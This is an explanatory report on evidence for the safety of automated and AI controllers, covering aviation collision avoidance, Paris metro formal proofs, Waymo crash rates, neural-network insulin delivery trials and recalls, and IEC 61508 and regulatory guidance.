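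Jet airliners now collide in mid-air about once in 650 million flight hours, but this low rate can't be attributed to ACAS Xa. Better air traffic control, training and procedures, together with TCAS, cut the rate by a factor of nearly 100 from its 1970 level.

Two accidents show that aircraft can collide even when collision-avoidance software works. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory. Pilots must now give the advisory priority. In January 2025, a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., although TCAS performed as intended. Katz and colleagues cite the 2025 crash as a reason to extend the protection to helicopters.

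### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts a fighter jet's path. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control without the pilot's approval and pulls up. It isn't a learned controller, but its record shows what a backup with a single function can achieve.

By April 2022, the US Air Force credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). The most common cause of these near-crashes was spatial disorientation, in which a pilot loses track of which way is up. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer's own account, lists 13 pilots saved in the 12 F-16s.

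Crediting a system with a save requires judging what would have happened without it. This is easy in two cases that Popular Science describes, in which F-16 pilots over Nevada passed out under high acceleration. It is harder when a pilot is disoriented, because the pilot might have noticed the danger and pulled up in time.

Needless interventions are also dangerous, since an unexpected pull-up could disrupt a low-level attack or a formation. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* explains that the system's designers therefore ranked avoiding such interventions above saving the aircraft. Pilots would probably switch off a system that repeatedly took control for no reason, and so lose its protection. Edwards Air Force Base describes years of adjustments to the predicted paths, recovery manoeuvres and height margins, both to widen the protection and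 to reduce false alarms. Pilots can also override a recovery.

The counts of saves show that the system works, but without a count of needless recoveries, they don't show how well it balances the two aims.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. If both figures are right, the system could prevent about 74% of all F-16 fatalities. It cannot prevent those from other causes, such as engine failures or mid-air collisions.

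### Paris metro software

French engineers have used formal proof on metro software since the 1980s. Their experience is a useful benchmark for AI-designed control software because it shows what specification and proof can achieve without AI.

RATP, the Paris transport operator, began using formal methods with SACEM, a computerised train protection system for the RER A line. Developers had followed a rigorous process to write more than 60,000 lines of code, but doubts about its safety remained. Engineers then built a formal model of the finished code. *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) reports that the engineers found about 20 unsafe scenarios and corrected them before the system entered service in 1989. Bonvoisin headed RATP's safety division.

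Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in 1998 as the city's first driverless metro line. Its engineers used the B method to verify the software as they developed it. They started from an abstract specification, added detail step by step, and proved that each step preserved the properties of the one before. The last step produced the program. All the safety-critical software, about 150,000 lines by Bonvoisin's count, was developed this way. Its developers reported that testing after the proof found no bugs in it.

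The proofs needed to cover only the safety-critical part of the software, which works out how far and how fast a train may travel. Another part drives the train within those limits and chooses where to stop. A learned controller could in principle take over the driving and save energy while the proved part continued to enforce the limits.

Bonvoisin acknowledges that the proofs cover application software or hardware, not the railway as a whole. A correct program can still receive wrong data about the track, so RATP uses a separate tool to check that data. Some system-level requirements came only from expert review, because suppliers kept their reasons secret. The skills needed to use the method are also rare. When RATP tried the B method on interlocking, the logic that prevents conflicting train routes, it found the language too unfamiliar to signalling engineers and used model checking instead.

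Siemens has replaced the original Line 14 system, which was 26 years old (Railway Technology, 2024). Siemens Mobility dates the first passengers under the new system to 26 February 2024. *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro*, published by CLEARSY, which sells the proof tool, still says that the software "continues to guarantee" the line's safety after more than 25 years. That long record applies to the old software, and the new system does not yet have a comparable one.

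### Traffic signals and trains

AI can design a traffic signal's timing plan in advance or control the signal live. A timing plan might give the main road 40 seconds of green and the side road 20 between 7 and 9 a.m. Engineers can check that the plan gives pedestrians enough time to cross, and the signals then follow it without any AI. In live control, a learned controller decides every few seconds whether to change the lights. A reported cut in delays from "AI signals" is hard to interpret without knowing which method was used. The same distinction applies to railways, where AI can write the timetable in advance or dispatch trains live.

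There seems to be no published field trial from 2025 or 2026 that shows how safely a learned controller runs signals or trains in live operation. Traffic signals should suit a learned controller fairly well, because conventional equipment can prevent conflicting greens whatever the controller requests. That equipment wouldn't stop the controller from leaving a side road on red for half an hour, so the specification would also need a maximum waiting time.

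### Waymo's crash rates

No complete specification exists for driving on city streets, so engineers cannot prove that a robotaxi's software meets one, and the main public evidence of its safety is statistical. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is about 180 crashes instead of roughly 1,020, regardless of fault.

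| Area | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers: injury crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does. The size of the improvement therefore depends largely on the human rate, and so on how Waymo calculated that rate.

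Waymo's crash data come from reports that US law requires, which include even minor contact. The human figure comes from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. It also raises the human figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

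The reduction in crashes causing serious injury or death is even larger, at 95%, but it is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected. With so few crashes, the true average could plausibly be as high as nine, which would still be about 85% fewer than expected.

The comparison does not correct for some differences. Crashes are more common late at night, and the mileage data don't show when people drive. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so the data don't show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver. The cities have little snow, and Quartz (2026) adds that the cars in the data drove only on urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance.

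Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports on an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Overall, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, but in Austin they had more. This doesn't contradict Waymo's own Austin figure, which covers later years and only crashes with injuries.

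Being safer than human drivers is also a much easier target than meeting a high safety integrity level (SIL). If the cars averaged 15 miles per hour, they drove for about 18 million hours and were in an injury crash about once every 100,000 hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. SIL 3 allows fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. The two figures measure different things, since other drivers caused some of the crashes. But at the cars' rate, a controller running continuously would cause an injury about every 11 years, which few chemical plant operators would accept.

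### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in November 2025. One of its engineering directors noted that collisions at higher speeds are more severe and that construction and police activity on freeways can differ from those on city streets (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

In April and May 2026, Waymo's robotaxis failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California. Waymo paused its freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The recall report described more than a dozen entries into closed work zones (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Freeway rides resumed in July (Engadget, 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway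 rides*).

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company says the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

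Driverless cars on city streets had problems too. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because some had passed school buses that were flashing their red lights. In May 2026 it paused service in Georgia and Texas after cars drove into flooded streets.

The crash figures and the ban are compatible. A car that drives past road workers without touching anyone adds mileage but no crash to the record, so the 82% figure can't measure the danger of entering closed work zones. The human benchmark also excludes freeways. To measure this danger, Waymo would have to count how many closed work zones its cars enter per thousand they encounter, and compare that rate with the rate for human drivers.

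The three cars' identical mistake at the same closure also matters for the statistics, because all cars with the same software may misread the same scene, much as both of Ariane 5's guidance units failed on the same number. A million miles driven by a thousand identical cars in familiar conditions is therefore weak evidence of how they would handle a situation that none of them has met. The November failures also came after Waymo had made corrections for the same problem, so even the company's own tests of its fix were unreliable.

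### Evidence for one controller only

Waymo's record is evidence about its own software, sensors and maps on the kinds of road where its cars drove the recorded miles. It doesn't show that another company's robotaxi is safe, even one with a similar neural network, because the two may fail in different situations. It doesn't fully cover Waymo's next software version either. Waymo says the crash comparison doesn't establish whether its cars are safe enough. It decides that before each release using a separate safety case, which is a structured argument supported by test results.

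Other industries can use the same method, but most would struggle to collect enough data. In the areas where Waymo operates, human drivers have an injury crash about every 265,000 miles, so a large fleet can show a lower rate within months. If conventionally controlled water tanks each overflow once every 100 years, and an AI-designed controller cuts that by 82%, a company would expect about two overflows instead of ten over 1,000 tank-years. That is just enough to show a difference, and a company with 20 tanks would need 50 years to collect the data.

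## Evidence from medicine

Medical researchers can compare controllers in randomised trials, which assign patients to controllers by chance. The best-studied case is automated insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes, a disease in which the body makes no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, a wearable pump delivers insulin, and a controller adjusts the delivery every 5 to 10 minutes, according to the review *Closed-loop therapy*.

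### Low glucose, high glucose and slow insulin

The controller adjusts insulin to try to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Too much insulin pushes glucose below this range, and the person has to eat sugar to raise it. If glucose falls far enough, they can become confused, have a seizure or lose consciousness. Too little insulin lets glucose rise, which can lead to ketoacidosis (dangerously acidic blood) within hours or days. Years of high glucose damage the eyes, nerves and blood vessels.

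Meals are the largest disturbance, and the controller detects them late. Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, found that the sensor shows a detectable rise only about 20 minutes after a meal. Food takes time to reach the blood, and glucose in the fluid around the sensor lags behind blood glucose. Insulin absorption adds another 30 to 100 minutes, according to *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*. A dose given at the first visible rise may therefore not act until 50 to 120 minutes after the meal.

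Most commercial systems are hybrid systems, which ask users to announce each meal and estimate its carbohydrate so that insulin can start working earlier. These estimates are often poor. Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues cite research in which people overestimated 49% of meals with less than 30 g of carbohydrate and underestimated 64% of those with 60 g or more.

Dose limits reduce the harm from a wrong estimate or a faulty controller, but a limit on each dose isn't enough because insulin keeps acting for hours. A system allowed to give 0.1 units every five minutes can give 2.4 units in two hours. For a person who needs one unit per 10 g of carbohydrate, that is enough for 24 g they may not have eaten. The controller therefore has to account for insulin that is still active.

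Systems also need a response to missing data. In a trial by Haidar, Legault and colleagues (2021), *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump*, the pump returned to the patient's usual background insulin rate after 20 minutes without contact with the controller or 30 minutes without sensor readings. Stopping insulin altogether would protect against low glucose but eventually cause ketoacidosis.

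### Controllers in commercial systems

Commercial insulin delivery systems mostly use model predictive control (MPC), PID or fuzzy logic. Fuzzy logic converts rules such as "if glucose is high and rising, give more" into doses. According to *Intelligent Insulin vs. Artificial Intelligence for Type 1 Diabetes*, Tandem's Control-IQ uses adaptive MPC and Medtronic's MiniMed 670G uses PID. Omnipod 5 and CamAPS FX also use MPC.

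These products usually learn by updating a few settings, such as the user's typical daily insulin need, in a formula that engineers wrote. The iLet, from Beta Bionics, adapts more than most. It starts from the user's body weight and then adjusts its own dosing. Users announce a meal only as "usual", "more than usual" or "less than usual", according to *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery*. Neural networks that choose the dose are still experimental.

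### The Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas

Researchers at the University of Virginia, who developed the algorithm behind Control-IQ, trained a neural network to imitate another of their predictive controllers. According to the UVA Center for Diabetes Technology's protocol, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), that controller had already been through three randomised trials. The network had run only in computer tests, using insulin data from thousands of people.

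Fifteen adults then used each controller for 20 hours at a hotel. Glucose was in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original, according to UVA School of Medicine's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024). The network needed about a sixth of the computation, which makes it easier to run on a pump's small processor. The trial was meant to show that a copy needing less computation could work, and its 300 patient-hours per controller provide no evidence that the copy controls glucose better.

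### The AIDANET pilot

AIDANET is designed to work without meal announcements. Pryor and colleagues (2025), in *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems*, tested a version small enough for existing pump hardware. Its network takes up about 11 KB, compared with about 3,500 KB for the version it imitates, according to Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*.

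Six adults spent one week with AIDANET and one with their usual care, a commercial hybrid system, in random order. On two of the seven AIDANET days they could enter meals, once by counting carbohydrates and once with a simplified "Easy Bolus".

| Period | Time at 70–180 mg/dL | Time below 70 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care, seven days | 63.3% | 0.9% |
| AIDANET, all seven days | 66.4% | 1.6% |
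| AIDANET, days without meal announcements | 67.7% | about 1.8%, calculated from the other AIDANET rows |
| AIDANET, carbohydrate-counting day | 57.1% | 0.6% |
| AIDANET, Easy Bolus day | 70.5% | 1.5% |

Participants spent about 23 minutes a day below the range with AIDANET and 13 with usual care. Nobody had a serious adverse event. The study had only six participants, so chance could explain all of these differences, and the researchers did not test them statistically.

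The participants were also supervised more closely than ordinary users. They spent about 36 hours at a hotel first, and staff monitored them remotely during the week at home, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET (MiniNET)*. Haidar and colleagues warn that remote monitoring can make a controller look safer than it is, because staff may step in before glucose falls too low.

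### Imitating an existing controller

Pryor and colleagues also compared the small network's doses with those the original algorithm would have given. The difference was less than 0.0317 units for 99% of the small automatic doses, and there was no difference when glucose was below 70 mg/dL.

The 31.7 thousandths of a unit is small but not negligible. Participants in Haidar and colleagues' trial had an average background rate of 1.1 units an hour, or about 92 thousandths every five minutes. If the network gave 31.7 thousandths too much at every five-minute step, the excess would reach 0.38 units in an hour, enough to cover about 3.5 g of carbohydrate. Random errors would largely cancel out, and feedback would correct part of a steady error. The 99% figure doesn't show whether the network's errors are random or steady.

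The other 1% of decisions could matter more. A controller that doses every five minutes makes 2,016 decisions a week, so about 20 would differ from the original by at least 31.7 thousandths. Perfect agreement when glucose is below 70 mg/dL doesn't rule out danger, because insulin acts after a delay and the dose that causes low glucose usually comes earlier, while glucose is still normal or high.

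If the copy closely imitates the original algorithm, engineers can use some of the original's record as evidence for the copy in situations like those in the recorded data, but not for a stomach illness or an unusual workout that the data don't include. The copy also reproduces the original's mistakes.

Formal verification could cover inputs that no participant produced. At four bytes per number, 11 KB holds about 2,800 parameters, within the range of the closed-loop networks that verifiers handled in the 2026 competition. Engineers might therefore be able to prove that the network never exceeds a chosen dose when glucose is below 100 mg/dL and falling. They would also need a model of the patient's body to prove that the patient stays safe.

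### What 1,008 patient-hours can reveal

Six people using AIDANET for seven days accumulate 1,008 patient-hours. Under the formula for failure-free testing, that many hours without a serious event would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is no higher than one event per patient every two weeks.

*Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* reports 1.82 cases of severe low glucose per 100 patient-years with a conventional automated system. At that rate, the pilot's 1,008 hours would produce an average of 0.002 cases. Even if a new controller's rate were a hundred times higher, there would be an 81% chance of no cases in the pilot. Showing with 95% confidence that the new controller's rate is below 1.82 per 100 patient-years would take about 165 patient-years without a case, or about 27 years with six participants.

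Even the 1.82 figure is rough. It comes from 129 people assigned to automated delivery for six months, so it probably represents only one case.

### Detecting meals with a neural network

Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues limited a neural network to detecting unannounced meals and estimating their size, while an MPC controller handled the background insulin. The system recommended a reduced dose for each detected meal because the insulin would be given late. For a 30 g meal that would normally need 3 units, it would recommend 2.25 units if the user responded 25 minutes after eating. A participant or researcher could change each recommendation before the insulin was delivered.

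In a trial that 13 adults completed, the network detected 20 of 24 meals, after an average of 26 minutes. Participants spent 10.8 percentage points less time with glucose above 180 mg/dL after meals than they did with model predictive control (MPC) alone, and low glucose did not increase significantly.

The network also flagged four meals that nobody had announced as study meals. One of these alarms came after a participant ate sugar to treat low glucose. The network wrongly classified the recovery as a meal, and insulin given then could have caused low glucose again. The researchers plan to switch off meal detection after a user reports eating sugar for this reason.

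The network was trained only on simulated patients, yet its average detection time in the trial was close to the 27.5 minutes predicted in simulation. The match was closer than at the Darmstadt heating network. But the trial included only 24 meals, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from 63% to 95%.

### Larger trials of automated insulin delivery

The evidence for automated insulin delivery as a whole is much stronger. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 65 randomised trials with 3,623 participants in which automated delivery increased time in the target glucose range by 11.74%. In the six-month trial with 129 users of automated delivery, those who began with good average glucose spent 4.8 percentage points less time below 70 mg/dL than people who injected insulin. These results come mainly from conventional controllers, so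 they don't show that a neural network would do as well.

Conventional algorithms can also work without meal announcements. *Fully closed-loop systems* describes a camp trial in which 16 adolescents used an open-source system for three days each with carbohydrate counts, rough meal sizes and no announcements. Average time in range was between 79.9% and 83.3% in all three modes. The camp setting and short test periods make a direct comparison with AIDANET's 67.7% unfair, but the trial shows that fully automated insulin delivery does not require a neural network.

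Rodrigues and colleagues found only seven randomised trials of AI-assisted insulin dosing, and some of those systems only recommend doses. In one trial, software recommended doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes over five days. Glucose was in range 76.4% of the time, compared with 73.6% when senior specialists chose the doses. Doctors accepted 98.9% of the recommendations, but they could reject any of them, so the trial doesn't show how safe the software would be without that check.

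### Anaesthesia and ventilation

Closed-loop anaesthesia adjusts drug doses using measurements such as brain activity, and closed-loop ventilation adjusts breathing support using oxygen and carbon dioxide levels. In both cases staff are nearby and can take over within seconds or minutes, whereas an insulin user may be asleep at home.

Joosten and colleagues (2020) randomised 90 surgical patients aged 60 or over to manual care or to separate automatic controllers for anaesthesia, fluids and ventilation. A week later, the typical patient had lost one point on a 30-point cognitive test after manual care and none after automated care. This result is more meaningful than steadier readings, although the trial was small and took place at one centre.

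The ACTiVE trial (2025) compared automated ventilation with carefully managed conventional ventilation in more than 1,000 intensive-care patients. Automation did not increase the number of days patients were alive and off the ventilator. A controller can therefore perform its immediate task without improving outcomes for patients. The trial tested conventional automation, so it offers no direct evidence about learned controllers.

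### Recalls and reported injuries

Trials are too small to reveal most rare faults, but recalls of products in use provide some evidence of them. In the United States, a recall can involve correcting software or issuing new instructions, as well as removing a product. Class I recalls are the most serious.

Three recent recalls involved the controller or how it handled sensor data. In one, described in the US Food and Drug Administration's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025), the Control-IQ+ controller could misjudge the glucose trend across a gap in sensor readings if glucose was above 255 mg/dL before or after the gap. It could then give too much or too little insulin. Tandem, the manufacturer, told users to turn off the controller and continue with the pump's fixed settings.

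Another defect in Control-IQ+ could trigger an unexpected correction dose when the system was paired with a G7 sensor, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026* (2025). In the iLet, late readings from the same sensor model could make the pump switch to dosing without sensor data, according to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iLet ACE Pump* (2026). In that mode, the pump stopped correcting high or low glucose unless the user entered a blood glucose reading. Testing with a simulated patient whose readings always arrive on time would not have exposed the iLet fault or the first Control-IQ+ fault.

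Other recalls involved the equipment around the controller. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* covers Abbott sensors that gave falsely low readings, which could lead people to skip insulin or eat too much. Many people use these sensors without an automated pump, so the reported deaths can't be attributed to closed-loop control. In a closed loop, though, the same false readings would lead a controller to withhold insulin.

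The FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* describes torn tubing inside some Omnipod 5 pumps, which let insulin leak before it reached the body. The controller may respond to the rising glucose with more insulin until it reaches its dose limit, which triggers an alert, so a limit meant to prevent overdoses can also help reveal a leak. Fierce Biotech's *Insulet issues voluntary correction for Omnipod devices in leaky insulin fault* reports a separate tear, in the tube just above the skin, that affected several Omnipod models.

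Tandem's Mobi pump had the opposite problem, because a protective function acted when it wasn't needed. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that false blockage alarms stopped the insulin until the user responded. Another recall occurred because a phone app could make Tandem's t:slim X2 pump shut down, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces Class I recall after insulin pump software causes 224 injuries*.

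| Part at fault | Product and date | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Control-IQ+, sensor gaps, February 2025 | 63 devices |
| Controller | Control-IQ+, unexpected dose, August 2025 | 122,958 devices |
| Controller and sensor data | iLet, March 2026 | 1,080 devices |
| Sensor | FreeStyle Libre 3, reports to January 2026 | 860 serious injuries, 7 deaths |
| Pump | Omnipod 5 internal tubing, reports to April 2026 | 476 serious injuries, no deaths |
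| Pump | Omnipod tube above the skin, 2026 | about 7 million pods, 24 serious events, no deaths |
| Pump alarm | Tandem Mobi, reports to October 2026 | 1,248 serious injuries, no deaths |
| Phone app | t:connect, reports to April 2024 | 85,863 devices, 224 injuries |

The sensor and pump faults account for 2,608 reports of serious harm. This doesn't prove that controllers are safer, because the recall entries for controller faults count devices, not injuries. None of the figures is a rate per hour of use, and a report of an injury doesn't establish its cause. But a learned controller that uses the same sensors and pumps would be exposed to the same faults.

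### FDA clearance and planned changes

FDA can assess the pump, sensor and controller as separate devices designed to work together. A pump that accepts commands from a separate controller is in Class II, the middle of three risk classes. The manufacturer usually has to show that a new pump is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. RegDataLab's *510(k) K253074* (2025) records that FDA cleared the Tandem Mobi in this way 44 days after receiving the application.

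Insulin controllers have had their own Class II category since FDA authorised Control-IQ in December 2019. A company seeking clearance for a neural-network controller could compare it with a conventional one, and showing that it closely imitates the conventional controller would help. But FDA also considers whether the new technology raises different safety questions, and a neural network may raise some, such as how it responds to unfamiliar inputs. Before clearance, researchers can test such a controller on patients under an investigational exemption, as the Virginia team did with its original predictive controller.

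Changes after clearance also need attention. FDA attributed the first Control-IQ+ fault to a "software design change" and the iLet fault to "software change control". Manufacturers normally need a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since a 2022 change in US law, they can instead ask FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, and then make the planned changes without another application as long as they follow the plan. In its December 2024 guidance for AI devices, FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

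For example, a company could plan to retrain its insulin-dosing network every six months on data from new users. The plan might require tests on patients whose data was not used in training, and forbid release if the new version gives more insulin than the old one when glucose is low or falling. A network that keeps learning from its wearer is harder to cover in such a plan, because each patient would soon have a different version. The plan would need limits that hold for every version, since no trial could test them all.

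## Standards, law and approval

A medical regulator clears each insulin controller before it goes on sale. Most factories and water companies have no agency that checks their control programs in this way. They follow technical standards and have an assessor review the evidence, and in the European Union they must also comply with laws on machinery and AI. When AI has designed the controller, the assessor must also decide how much the reliability of that AI matters.

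### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a given operating environment. EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, takes this definition from the British defence standard Def Stan 00-56. For example, the main claim might be that a water tank overflows less than once in 20,000 years. Smaller claims support it, each with its own evidence, so an assessor can see which claims depend on a missing test.

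EL-Sayed, who works for the certification company UL Solutions, criticises the software part of IEC 61508 for listing techniques without showing which combination is enough to justify a claim that a system is safe. A developer could use many of the techniques and still have no argument for the system's safety.

Suppose a language model wrote the program for the tank's monitor, which closes the valve at a reading of 2.66 m. An assessor would need at least the following.

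| Part of the case | Evidence for the tank | Question for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | An analysis of overflow, loss of supply and their causes | Did anyone consider a valve that becomes stiff? |
| Specification | The 2.8 m limit, the calculation behind 2.66 m, and example runs that people chose in advance | Did the same language model write the specification and the program? |
| Tools | Versions of the language model, checker and compiler, and proof that the checker rejects a faulty program | Who would notice a false proof? |
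| Installed version | A digital fingerprint that matches the approved file | Who else can load a program onto the PLC? |
| Change control | A list of changes that require a new check | Who tells the programmers about a new pump? |
| Incident response | Steps for taking manual control, saving the logs and reporting the event | Have the night staff practised them? |

The safety evidence can become outdated even if the program doesn't change. The figure of 2.66 m depends on the valve stopping the flow within 5 seconds, so the safety case needs a recent timing test as well as a proof.

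### Approving a tool and approving its output

The current edition of IEC 61508 divides development tools into three classes. As EL-Sayed explains, a T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that ends up in the running code. A T2 tool, such as a static analyser, can miss a fault but can't create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, can put a fault into the code. By these definitions, a language model that writes PLC programs is T3 and a model checker is T2.

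Developers need either evidence that a T3 tool conforms to its specification or documentation, or effective measures to control failures that the tool's faults could cause in the finished system. Nobody can specify which program a language model will write for every possible request, so a company using one would have to rely on such measures. The company must also qualify each new version of a tool. If the supplier of an online language model updates it, the installed program is unaffected, but the evidence about the old model doesn't automatically cover programs the new one writes.

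EL-Sayed objects that the current edition does not scale its tool requirements to the SIL or require an analysis of the risks from tool errors. The draft third edition, as EL-Sayed describes it, has a table that gives the minimum level of confidence developers must establish in a tool, based on the safety impact, graded from 1 to 4, and the chance of catching the tool's errors.

| Safety impact | Code generator: errors caught on its output / caught later / not caught | Checker: errors caught on its output / caught later / not caught |
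|---|---|---|
| 1 | None / 1 / 1 | None / 1 / 1 |
| 2 | None / 1 / 2 | None / 1 / 1 |
| 3 | 1 / 2 / 3 | 1 / 2 / 2 |
| 4 | 1 / 3 / 4 | 1 / 2 / 3 |

At confidence level 1, the draft strongly recommends only a plan for using the tool and documentation for its users. At level 3, it also strongly recommends evidence that the tool's developers specified and verified it. A language model that writes code with a safety impact of 3 would need level 3 if nobody caught the errors in its code, but only level 1 if another tool reliably caught them.

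This makes the checker much more important than the language model, and errors count as "caught" only if the checker catches all the relevant ones. In the PLCWorld gripper example, the checker approved a faulty program because the properties it checked contained the same misreading of a sensor as the code. A company that counted those errors as caught would have chosen too low a level. The checker's own errors also matter, as the false proofs in the steel-rolling audit showed. A second, independently written checker could catch some of them.

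Approving a tool doesn't approve what people make with it. A certified compiler will correctly translate a program that closes a valve at the wrong time and floods the site. ISO/IEC give the example of developers who train a neural network with TensorFlow, which is uncertified, and then convert it with TensorRT, which is certified. The certificate is evidence that the conversion is correct, but not that the network learned the right behaviour. Conversely, an assessor can approve a program written by a language model that hasn't been qualified as a tool, if there is enough independent evidence about the program.

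### What IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 require

IEC 61508 covers safety functions in any industry, and IEC 61511 takes the same approach to process plants such as refineries. Both apply at every stage, from hazard analysis and specification through design, testing and operation to later modifications. Before the hazard is present, people sufficiently independent of the project must assess whether the safety function achieves the required safety.

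An AI-written ladder program fits this process fairly well, because engineers can review and test it like any other. IEC 61511 covers programs in restricted languages such as ladder logic, and refers developers who use general-purpose languages to IEC 61508. Fink and colleagues point out that IEC 61511 does not address neural networks for safety instrumented systems. IEC's *Functional safety* (2026), a complete set of the standard released in February, still contains the 2016 main part with its 2017 amendment.

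Neural networks fit IEC 61508 poorly in several places. ISO/IEC went through its recommended software techniques one by one:

- **Tracing requirements.** It is hard to write a complete requirement for "detect all pedestrians", who include people in wheelchairs. Some existing standards avoid the problem with measurable requirements, such as how accurately a certain number of pixels must register a person.
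- **Coding rules.** Developers can apply these to the libraries that run a network, but hardly to the trained network itself.
- **Formal verification.** Some is possible, but hardly for a whole AI system.
- **Changes.** Impact analysis and repeat verification still apply, and developers should decide in advance which events require a change and what they will do.

The first problem is smaller for a tank, where the requirement is a level in metres. Engineers can also verify a whole closed loop if it is small enough, as with the two-neuron controller.

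ISO/IEC sort AI technology into three classes. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which are available. No adequate set of methods was known for Class III in 2024, even for AI used only as a design tool. A large language model probably belongs in Class III, so on a literal reading there is no accepted way to use one to help design a safety function. The draft tool rules in IEC 61508 are more practical, because their requirements depend on whether someone catches the tool's mistakes.

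### Standards in December 2026

In *Standards Development*, the 61508 Association says it expects the third edition of IEC 61508 in early 2027. The final text of the software part was ready for formal approval on 1 June 2026, and voting closed on 13 November. According to IEC, the software part adds tool requirements, clarifies the requirements on formal methods and introduces rules for regression testing, which checks that a change hasn't broken something that worked before. The general part has more detailed rules on the competence of staff and the independence of those who check their work.

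The new edition covers AI mostly by referring to other documents. Under a 2025 draft that BSI published for comment, the standard applies directly to Class I technology, and to Class II technology together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440.

That technical specification was still in development in December 2026. DIN, the German standards body, describes Part 1, which will contain the requirements, on its project page *Artificial intelligence*. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes the guidance in Part 2 and the joint group of AI and functional safety experts writing the series. Part 3 contains examples, and voting on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft is an early version for national bodies to comment on, and a technical specification needs another vote before publication.

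IEC 61508 could therefore come out before the document it relies on for Class II. Until that document is published, companies have ISO/IEC's 2024 technical report, which contains advice but no requirements that a product can be certified against. A supplier cannot truthfully advertise a neural network as "certified to TS 22440" in December 2026, because that certification doesn't exist yet.

### The December 2025 guidance

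The advice from CISA and its partner agencies in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK applies to AI already running in or connected to a plant. The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can produce plausible but false information that operators might act on.

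The agencies also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions. AI may respond too slowly for the process, and problems can grow before operators notice them. The agencies don't oppose every use of learned software near the equipment, and they note that some modern PLCs already run small trained models for tasks such as detecting anomalies and keeping equipment in a known safe state.

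For plants that use AI, the agencies recommend:

- testing it on separate equipment before production
- setting thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to people
- logging the AI's decisions under its own identity, so that investigators can distinguish them from an operator's
- adding the AI's possible failures to existing safety and incident procedures
- sending data out of the control network without giving the AI permanent access to it

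Under these voluntary recommendations, companies should also require suppliers to tell them if an AI product turns out to give bad advice or take inappropriate action, and should control when its AI features are switched off.

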